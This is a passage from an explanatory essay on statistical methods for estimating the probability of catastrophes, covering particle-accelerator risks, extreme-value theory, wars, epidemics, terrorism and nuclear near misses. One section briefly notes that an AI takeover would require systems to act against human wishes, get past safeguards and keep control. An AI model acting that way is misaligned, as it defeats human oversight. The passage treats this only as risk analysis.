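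They got round this by using the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since few regions of space would last long enough to produce late ones. Suppose decay destroys a region on average once in *τ* years. The chance that the region lasts until a planet forms at time *t*ₚ, and then for a further *t*ₒ until observers evolve, is

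exp(−(*t*ₚ + *t*ₒ)/*τ*) = exp(−*t*ₚ/*τ*) × exp(−*t*ₒ/*τ*).

Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but that factor is the same for every formation date, so it cancels out. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by exp(−*t*ₚ/*τ*). They found that if *τ* were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. The Brookhaven safety report had suggested that nature would set off such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators. If so, a natural rate below one per billion years puts the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

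Thomas also considers Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect method unnecessary. If survival counts as evidence, 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay puts *τ* above about 4.5 billion years at the 5% level, compared with 2.5 billion by their method. Both results imply a very low natural rate.

The original safety case relied on looser bounds. Arnon Dar and two colleagues put the risk of a strangelet disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years and called this safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent objected. He multiplied their bound by a world population of six billion, got up to 120 expected deaths, and doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, one of Dar's co-authors, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent answered that people are usually more averse to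 one huge loss than to many small ones, so 120 expected deaths understates how bad the risk is. He took British rules for nuclear waste to suggest a limit of less than 10⁻¹⁵ a year for a risk to everyone. Even Tegmark and Bostrom's later bound is a thousand times higher than that.

Brookhaven's reviewers, Wit Busza and three colleagues, first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped such comments after Kent criticised them. Kent later guessed that they had been misled by considering the case where RHIC was almost certain to cause a disaster. On their most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would then have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been exp(−10,000), so its survival seems like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have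 made only one such strangelet on average, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been exp(−1), or 37%. Its survival is therefore little evidence against a risk of that size.

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero, as current theory predicts. But the limits also depend on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described hypothetical strangelets that the evidence from the Moon and stars would not rule out. The reviewers accepted this possibility but considered the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets strong enough by itself.

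### When the argument itself may be wrong

The next machine was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a number is far larger.

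Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this complaint into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

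If anything, a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. Dar's strangelet bound took about 30 steps to derive, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The flaw may also be something missing from the model or theory behind the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from inside.

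The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. The table varies this number and keeps the other two from the example.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the last row, the possibility of a mistake makes no difference. To choose a row, we have to estimate how likely the catastrophe would seem if the safety argument had never existed, which brings back the problem of choosing a prior. Ord and his co-authors concede that few people have much idea what this number is for the LHC. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15% for the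 LHC to be acceptable. They think it too bold to assume this without further argument.

It could be much lower, because a strangelet disaster requires several separate hypotheses about strange matter to be true together, and an error in a safety report does not make any of them true. Ord and colleagues stress that RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument had ignored observation selection. Yet the corrected calculation put the maximum risk lower than the original had. The discovery is therefore good evidence that experts miss flaws, but only weak evidence that a flawed safety argument means the machine is dangerous.

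Ord and his co-authors point out that an estimate of one in a billion can rise a great deal but can hardly fall, which is their answer to the objection that a mistake could just as easily mean the report overstated the risk. The adjustment is small for moderate estimates. With the same one in a thousand chance of a flaw, an estimate of 10% would stay between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the value of P(X|not A). The formula therefore undermines a claim of near-perfect safety much more than it undermines a figure like Hubinger's, although a figure based on personal judgement has a far greater chance of error than one in a thousand.

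A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the problem. The 2008 safety study of black holes at the LHC, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, gave three arguments. First, several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that did no harm. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

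In the one-in-a-billion example, adding a second argument with its own one in a thousand chance of failure lowers the overall risk. If the two arguments share no weak points, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the overall risk falls to about two in a billion. If a tenth of the flaws that would defeat one would also defeat the other, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, and the overall risk is about one in ten million. Such overlap is likely in physics. As Kent points out, the cosmic ray evidence depends on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could undermine both the theoretical and the empirical case for safety.

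## When can small events predict large ones?

A count of years without a catastrophe leaves out any evidence from smaller events. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the largest events on record to estimate how often even larger ones will happen. Cirillo and Taleb note in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) that Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build their dykes. The paper applies the same method to epidemics.

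### The highest value of each year

Suppose an engineer has a long series of daily sea levels. She divides it into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the highest level from each. These are the block maxima. Suppose also that the daily levels are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If the maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into any stable pattern as the blocks get longer, a limit theorem shows that the pattern must be a generalized extreme value distribution. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils*, a guide to modelling catastrophes, gives its formula:

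Pr(maximum ≤ *x*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ sets the level of a typical maximum and σ sets the spread. The shape parameter ξ controls the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(*x* − μ)/σ]}, and the tail thins out exponentially. If ξ is negative, the highest possible value is μ − σ/ξ. The engineer doesn't need to know the distribution of the daily levels, just as a pollster can use the bell curve for an average without knowing the distribution of the individual responses.

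To find the level that the sea has a 1/*T* chance of exceeding in any one year, set the formula equal to 1 − 1/*T* and solve for *x*:

*x* = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/*T*)]^(−ξ) − 1}.

*T* is the return period and *x* the return level. A 100-year flood, for example, has a 1% chance of happening each year.

The table compares three imaginary coasts with μ = 3 metres and σ = 0.4 metres.

| Shape ξ | 2-year level | 100-year level | 10,000-year level | Upper limit |
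|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.1 m | 4.2 m | 4.7 m | 5.0 m |
| 0 | 3.1 m | 4.8 m | 6.7 m | none |
| 0.2 | 3.2 m | 6.0 m | 13.6 m | none |

Ordinary years look almost the same on all three coasts, but a dyke built for the 10,000-year level would need to be nearly three times as high on the third coast as on the first. The upper limit is only an estimate, and some heatwaves have exceeded the limits that scientists had fitted to earlier temperatures.

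### Every event above a threshold

Block maxima waste data, because a year with three great floods contributes only one. The alternative is to keep every event above a high threshold *u*. A second limit theorem, by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, shows that for a wide class of distributions the amount *w* by which events exceed the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

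Pr(*X* > *u* + *w*, given *X* > *u*) = (1 + ξ*w*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The shape ξ is the same as before, but σ now depends on the threshold. Multiplying by the share of events that exceed *u* gives the probability for any one event. The approximation improves as the threshold rises, but neither theorem specifies how high the threshold must be.

When ξ is positive, this formula is approximately a power law for very large events. An event that exceeds some large size has a probability of about *k*^(−α) of exceeding *k* times that size, where the exponent α is 1/ξ. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. When α is 1 or below, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of the record tends to keep growing as new events arrive.

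Small differences in α have a large effect on the estimate. If a disaster has killed more than a million people, the chance that it kills more than 800 million, about a tenth of humanity, is 800^(−α). This is 3.5% when α is 0.5, 0.13% when α is 1 and 0.004% when α is 1.5.

A short record is rarely enough to tell these exponents apart. With *n* events above the threshold, the standard error of a fitted exponent is about α/√*n*. If the estimate from ten events is 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, which includes all three values. With a hundred events, the interval narrows to 0.8 to 1.2, but the chance of exceeding 800 million deaths still ranges from 0.03% to 0.46%. Narrowing that range to a factor of two would take about 1,400 disasters with more than a million deaths. Lowering the threshold brings in more events, but the smaller events may follow a different pattern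 from those in the tail.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are the most favourable case because gravity acts in the same way on bodies of every size, and astronomers have catalogued thousands of asteroids. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated the paths of five million asteroids at least 140 metres wide over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, a rate of four hits per billion asteroids per year. For the estimated 22,800 real asteroids of this size, that means one impact every 11,000 years on average.

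Nugent and her co-authors gauged the uncertainty by adding or removing one of the three hits, but the usual 95% interval for a count of three is much wider. It runs from 0.6 to 8.8, or one impact every 3,800 to 53,000 years. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a model of the asteroid population based on a decade of telescope observations, puts the chance of such an impact in this millennium at about 4.5%, or one every 22,000 years. Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate was almost identical. Other estimates range from about a fifth of that rate to eleven times it, but they have shown no trend since the early ones. Nugent and her co-authors take this as evidence that undiscovered asteroids have orbits like those of the known ones. Objects from other star systems are a possible exception, since astronomers had found only two when they wrote the paper.

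Even for asteroids, extrapolating from small impacts can overstate how often large ones occur. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates 1.5 to 1.7 impacts per million years by asteroids wider than a kilometre. Combined with the *NEOMOD 2* rate for 140 metres, this implies that the impact rate falls roughly as diameter to the power of 1.7. Extending that relationship gives about 105 impacts per billion years by asteroids wider than five kilometres. But large asteroids become rare faster than this, and *NEOMOD 3* cites an estimate of only 16 to 32.

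Astronomers can find this error because they can count the large asteroids directly. They can also track individual asteroids to forecast impacts, instead of relying on the long-run rate. For asteroids wider than a kilometre, that rate implies about a 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact per century. But the 95% that astronomers have tracked pose no meaningful threat, and counting only the remaining 5% gives the 1 in 120,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites.

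### Wars

In the mid-20th century, Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist and pacifist, proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars start at random at a constant rate. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.53. (Clauset reports 1.53, the exponent of the probability density, which is always larger by one.)

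The fit gives a probability for another war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which caused 16.6 million battle deaths. About 54% of wars reach the threshold of 7,061 deaths, and those that do have a (16.6 million/7,061)^(−0.53), or 1.6%, chance of reaching 16.6 million. Any new war therefore has a 0.9% chance of becoming that large. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and at that rate a century would have about 52 wars and a 37% chance of at least one that large. Clauset averaged over many refits to resampled data and got 43%.

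He also extended the curve to a war with a billion battle deaths, 60 times as many as in the Second World War. According to Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, his median forecast for the wait was 1,339 years. This forecast is sensitive to the exponent, which has a standard error of 0.07. Moving the exponent by that amount in either direction changes the median wait to about 580 or 3,000 years.

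All of this assumes stationarity, which many scholars reject because there have been few large wars since 1945. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying process never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least this quiet. He calculated that the quiet would have to last about another hundred years to count as significant evidence of a change. The 95 wars in the data are therefore too few to show whether the risk has changed or stayed constant. A reanalysis of the same battle-death data, published by the University of Oslo, reached partly different conclusions.

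In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) used a longer record of 565 conflicts over two thousand years. They fitted the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths and found a shape parameter of 1.5, which means an exponent of 0.67 and an infinite mean. But the true mean must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive.

They dealt with this by stretching the scale of deaths. If *H* is the world population (7.2 billion in 2015) and *L* a lower threshold, they replaced each death toll *Y* with

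*Z* = *L* − *H* ln[(*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)].

The method stretches death tolls in a way that hardly changes small ones. A toll of 800 million becomes about 850 million, but 7 billion becomes about 26 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinite. The method then fits the generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched values and converts the result back. For conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people in today's population, the estimated mean was 37 million deaths, about twice the average of the recorded conflicts. The method gives a finite mean, but it cannot give a probability of extinction, because an infinite stretched value always has probability zero. It also assumes that the power law continues until a war has killed a large part of humanity, although wars might end much earlier for lack of soldiers, supplies or public support.

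*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Repeated multiplication of this kind produces heavy tails, which is a reason to expect small and large wars to lie on one curve. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very deadly, while wars between states showed no such tendency. But the evidence on wars between states consists of 97 yearly changes in 18 wars, none of them close to a world war in scale.

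### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Only about 25 exceeded the threshold of 200,000 deaths. The fitted shape parameter was 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The exponent is the reciprocal of the shape parameter, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.7. That is too wide to distinguish the three exponents in the earlier example, even with almost 2,500 years of data.

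The tail may not follow a power law. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same 72 epidemics well with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. When he simulated 72 values from this distribution, they passed the checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence for a power law. He also fitted a power law and found an exponent of 0.34 with a threshold of 33,000 deaths, but the exponent rose as he raised the threshold, as expected if the log-normal were correct.

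Corral's power-law and log-normal curves are hard to tell apart within the record but diverge beyond it. For an epidemic that has killed more than a million people, the power law gives a 10% chance of more than 800 million deaths, while the log-normal gives 1.5%. The log-normal also has a finite mean even without capping deaths at the world population.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity, the share of the world population that an epidemic killed per year, and found an exponent of 0.71. They did not assume a constant rate of epidemics, because the number per year varied ninefold. They also noted that the theory of block maxima requires many events in each block, but no year in their record had more than 12.

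An alternative method allows the rate of epidemics to change over time. If *P* is the chance that one epidemic stays below a given intensity, the chance that all *n* epidemics in a year do so is *P*ⁿ. Averaging *P*ⁿ over the yearly counts in a twenty-year period gives the yearly probability for that period. By this method, an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu of 1918 to 1920 had a return period of 91 years at the time, but 400 years at the rates of 2000 to 2019. The standard method with a constant rate gives 235 years for both periods. If new diseases emerged three times as often as now, as recent trends suggest they might, the return period would fall from 400 years to 127.

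This approach still assumes that the distribution of intensities never changes. Marani and his co-authors left out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments had altered their course, but they applied the curve from earlier epidemics to the present. In a conference abstract with the same title, they extrapolated their results to estimate an average wait of less than 12,000 years for a pandemic that kills most of humanity, assuming that a vaccine takes a year. Killing half of humanity in a year would take an intensity almost 90 times that of the Spanish flu, the most intense epidemic in their record.

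### Terrorist attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether the smaller attacks could have been used to predict one of this size. They removed 9/11 from the data and fitted a power law, with an exponent of 1.4, to the tail of what remained. Under this fit, each attack had about a 0.0027% chance of being at least as deadly as 9/11, so the chance of at least one such attack among 13,274 was 1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274, or 30%.

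Letting the threshold vary raised this to 35%, while two other curves that fitted about as well gave 19% and 11%. All four figures are high enough that 9/11 needs no special explanation. The attack was a little more than five times as large as any other in the record, so even different curves gave estimates that differed by at most a factor of about three.

Forecasts were less certain because they also required an assumption about the number of future attacks. For 2012 to 2021, the chance of another attack as deadly as 9/11 was 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. A decade of data could hardly test the curves, since ten years without such an attack, at 2,000 deadly attacks a year, would favour the log-normal over the power law by only 1.5 to 1. Paddock's (2013) editorial introducing the published discussion of the paper included among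 the disputed assumptions the choice of model for extreme events and the treatment of attacks as independent draws from one distribution.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended the power law to an attack that kills everyone and estimated a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. He advised against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension adds seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would lower the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. The exponent of the density also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period studied. When the curve is extended from ten deaths to eight billion, that difference changes the probability by a factor of about 20 trillion.

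The table puts the war, epidemic and terrorism results on the same scale. The last column shows how much rarer an event becomes when its size increases tenfold.

| Events | Study | Start of the fitted tail | Exponent α | Tenfold larger events are rarer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | Clauset | 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Armed conflicts | Cirillo and Taleb | 25,000 deaths | 0.67 | 4.6 times |
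| Epidemics, by deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 200,000 deaths | 0.62 | 4.1 times |
| Epidemics, by intensity | Marani and colleagues | 1 death per million people a year | 0.71 | 5.2 times |
| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and Woodard | 10 deaths | 1.4 | 25 times |

### When the largest events have different causes

Extrapolation is most reliable when one stable process produces events of every size and the record contains many events near the size in question. The first condition matters more, because researchers cannot detect a cause that operates only in large events by collecting more data about small ones.

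*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) argued that the largest events often have causes that play little part in small ones. Sornette uses "black swan" for an unusually large event from the same distribution as the small ones. If great earthquakes are black swans, each is a small earthquake that "did not stop growing", as *Prediction* (2010) puts it. A "dragon-king" comes from an additional mechanism and lies outside the power law that the smaller events follow, much as a king's fortune can lie outside the distribution of his subjects' wealth. Sornette's examples of dragon-kings include financial crashes, epileptic seizures and the rupture of materials. In a crash, falling prices force investors to sell, which pushes prices down further, and this feedback is weak on ordinary days.

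A curve fitted to ordinary events would make a dragon-king look far too unlikely, but its special mechanism may give warning signs. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette reports that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices. Dragon-kings are hard to identify from size alone, however, because heavy-tailed distributions often produce one event far larger than the rest. Clauset and Woodard showed that an ordinary power law could account for 9/11, even though it looked like an outlier.

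### Why AI incidents cannot be extended to a takeover

Existing databases of AI incidents are a poor basis for fitting a tail, because the process that produces the incidents is changing quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses grow. Its leading example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. Its leading example from 2025 is a Minnesota solar company's lawsuit against Google over false claims in AI search results, which cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A single curve fitted to both years would mix different systems, uses and levels of exposure.

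A more basic problem is that these incidents differ in kind from a takeover. A false answer does more damage when more people rely on it, but a takeover would require AI systems to act against human wishes, get past safeguards and keep control. Deaths and financial losses don't measure progress towards a takeover, which might begin without much of either. As titotal points out, a curve fitted to deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

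The danger might also rise suddenly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models a system whose behaviour jumps when a fluctuating quantity crosses a critical level. In some circumstances, the probability of a crossing closely matches the tail of the distribution of resulting damage. To use this result, an analyst would need to know which quantity matters and how close it is to the critical level. Incidents recorded below that level may contain no information about either.

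When data are missing, some modellers use data from a similar system. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the example of an AI-driven robot in a warehouse. The model starts with data on robots without AI, then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, whose size follows a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalized Pareto. Experts can choose ε and the parameter ξ, which sets how heavy the tail is, and revise both as data arrive. This may work for a warehouse, where failures are frequent enough to correct a bad guess. For a catastrophe, the guess would determine the answer. If ξ is 0.5, about one extreme failure in a trillion would be at least a million times the size of the smallest ones, compared with about one in 10,000 if ξ is 1.5.

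Extreme-value methods work better for narrower questions about AI. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the worst outputs of one fixed language model over a known mix of queries.

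## Can related events and near misses supply the missing data?

Statisticians studying wars, epidemics and asteroid impacts can use records of smaller ones. When a catastrophe has no smaller versions, they can sometimes use other evidence, such as incidents that could have escalated into it. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, argued that statisticians can make a useful contribution even when an event has never occurred. Their example was the chance that one person's vote decides a US presidential election.

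### The vote that decides an election

Each US state has a number of electoral votes, and almost every state gives all of them to the candidate who wins there. One person's vote is decisive if the state is otherwise tied, or one vote short of a tie, and its electoral votes then settle the national result. So

P(vote is decisive) = P(state is tied) × P(state settles the election, given that it is tied).

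The first factor comes from a forecast of the state's result. The forecast is a bell curve over the possible vote shares, centred on the most likely one. With *n* voters, the possible shares are 1/*n* apart, so the chance of landing on exactly 50% is the height of the curve there, *f*(0.5), divided by *n*:

P(state is tied) ≈ *f*(0.5)/*n*.

Suppose the forecast gives the Democrat 51% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 2 million people vote. The height of the curve at 50% is

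*f*(0.5) = [1/(0.02√(2π))] × exp[−0.01²/(2 × 0.02²)] = 17.6.

Dividing by 2 million gives a chance of a tie of about 9 in a million. A vaguer forecast, with a standard deviation of 10 points, gives about 2 in a million.

The second factor requires a joint forecast for all the states, because a tie in one state is evidence about the others. A tie in Utah, which is strongly Republican, would probably mean a Democratic landslide elsewhere, in which case Utah's electoral votes would make no difference. Gelman and his co-authors fitted a model to the elections from 1948 to 1988, using polls, economic growth and each state's past votes. For each state, they added a hypothetical tie to the data, refitted the model and simulated the other states 1,250 times.

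They also did a rough check against history. In two of those 11 elections, switching 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner. For a state with 10 electoral votes, this suggests a second factor of about ½ × 2/11 × 10/50, or 1.8%. The ½ is there because casting a vote has half the effect of switching one. Multiplying by 9 in a million gives about 1 in 6 million for the imaginary state.

For the 1992 election, the full model puts the chance that a single vote is decisive at about 1 in 10 million in most states and 1 in 3.5 million in Vermont. In landslide years such as 1972, the chance falls to one in hundreds of millions. Gelman and colleagues trust the landslide figures less because those figures depend on the tail of the forecast.

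Many earlier researchers had used a binomial model, which assumes that voters choose independently and with the same probability. With 2 million voters, this gives the vote share a standard deviation of only 0.035 percentage points. Real forecasts miss a state's result by around 3 points, because the same news and the same economy move many voters together. If each voter is equally likely to choose either candidate, the binomial model gives a 1 in 1,800 chance of a tie, about 60 times the figure from the forecast. If each voter has a 51% chance of choosing one candidate, the chance of a tie drops to about 10⁻¹⁷⁷. The model's answer therefore depends almost entirely on a one-point difference in voters' probabilities, which nobody can forecast reliably.

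The two approaches also differ on the effect of electorate size. When the number of voters, *n*, quadruples, the chance of a tie halves under the fair-coin model but falls to a quarter when calculated by dividing a forecast curve by *n*. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on US and European elections and found that the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/*n*.

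### Why the method works for elections

Close elections are common enough to check the calculation. Of the 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, 6 had a margin of fewer than 10 votes, 49 of fewer than 100 and 585 of fewer than 1,000. The count rises almost in proportion to the margin, by about 0.5 elections per vote. Extending this rate to a margin of zero gives a chance of about 0.5/20,597, or 1 in 41,000, that one vote decides a randomly chosen House election.

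This works because a tie is one point on a continuous scale, the margin, which officials measure at every election. The same voters and method of counting can produce a margin of 50 votes or a margin of zero.

In *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*, a blog post about the paper, Gelman suggested a general method of using data to estimate how often the more common "precursor" events happen, then using a model for the step from there to the rare event. Jim Hammitt, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, was sceptical, arguing that for a well-understood process, a count of zero is no different in principle from any other, since it still yields a confidence interval or a posterior. Gelman replied that there had been no ties in about 50 presidential elections, which would make the simple Bayesian estimate 1 in 52. He preferred to use the chance that a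 state comes within 10,000 votes of a tie.

Hammitt is right that a count of zero can yield an estimate, but Gelman's method uses much more evidence. Its weak point is the model for the last step, from near misses to the event itself. In elections that step is small, and the House results confirm it. For nuclear war, nobody measures closeness every year on an agreed scale, and leaders on the brink of war may behave quite differently from leaders in an ordinary dispute.

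### Weighing near misses

Engineers use precursors too, meaning lesser events or near misses on the path to an accident. Vicki Bier's 1993 paper on statistical methods for accident precursors covers ways of adding such events to a record with very few accidents. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor program, analysts work out which safeguards failed and which remained after a reactor incident, then calculate the probability that the remaining ones would also have failed and the core would have been damaged.

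If *k* incidents happen in *T* years, and incident *i* had a probability *pᵢ* of ending in the accident, the estimated rate of accidents is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₖ*)/*T* per year.

An estimate built from many near misses can depend mostly on a judgement about the worst one. Suppose a type of plant has ten incidents in 50 years, and analysts judge that nine had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster and one had a 1 in 10 chance. These probabilities add up to 0.109, which gives a rate of about 0.2% a year, and the one serious incident accounts for more than 90% of it. If the analysts had rated that incident at 1 in 100, the estimated rate would be about 0.04% a year.

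In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman illustrates the method with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Fires on other aircraft could have supplied rough probabilities for the last two steps. Hellman thinks such an analysis might have grounded the plane in time. But he chose this chain of events knowing how the crash had happened. An analyst in 1999 would also have had to consider engine faults and the pieces of rudder that had come off in flight.

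### From the Cuban Missile Crisis to nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published an estimate of this kind for nuclear war in 2008. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains it for students. He considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, and multiplied four numbers:

1. Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. They were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again in the 1980s, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe.
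2. One of the three did lead to a crisis, in 1962, so the chance is 1/3.
3. The chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is 10% to 50%.
4. The chance that this use leads to full-scale war is also 10% to 50%.

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or between 2% and 39% over a century. Hellman calls this range a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war, but it is a lower bound only if the last two numbers in the multiplication are not too high.

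Together, the first two steps amount to only one observed crisis in 50 years. Had Hellman found six possible triggers instead of three, the first number would have doubled and the second halved, leaving their product unchanged. The usual 95% interval for a count of one in 50 years runs from 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman later merged the two steps, partly because fewer parameters leave less room for unconscious bias. Another analyst might also count different crises. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, includes the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as well as the 1962 crisis, and estimates an average of 57 years between crises.

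The third step is the most disputed, and the people who lived through the crisis also disagreed about it. Kennedy's odds of one in three to even were far above the estimate of about 1% given by his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared that he would not live to see another Saturday night. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled that he and others had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. The table shows how this disagreement affects the estimate, assuming a 2% annual chance of a crisis.

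| Chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use | Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 0.02% | 2% |
| 10% (Hellman's lower figure) | 0.2% | 18% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.67% | 49% |
| 50% (Kennedy's and Hellman's upper figure) | 1% | 63% |

Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's estimates because the two men did not know all the dangers. American destroyer crews did not know that the Soviet submarines they were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes, and one submarine captain reportedly ordered his armed. Soviet forces in Cuba also had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against the invasion that many of Kennedy's advisers wanted.

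These discoveries are good reasons to go above 1%, but they don't determine how far. Another officer talked the submarine captain down. Moscow, after some debate, ordered its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons. When a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane, Kennedy did not order the retaliation he had agreed to in advance. Someone who expects leaders to avoid nuclear war can cite the same incidents as evidence.

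Hellman's suggested weights for individual incidents are very rough. He considers 25% a reasonable chance that the submarine would have used its torpedo, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. For the 1999 confrontation with Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo, he suggests starting at a 50% chance that NATO's commander there would have obeyed an order that risked combat. An American general gave the order, and the commander, a British general, refused it. Two officers are a tiny sample, and they were not chosen at random.

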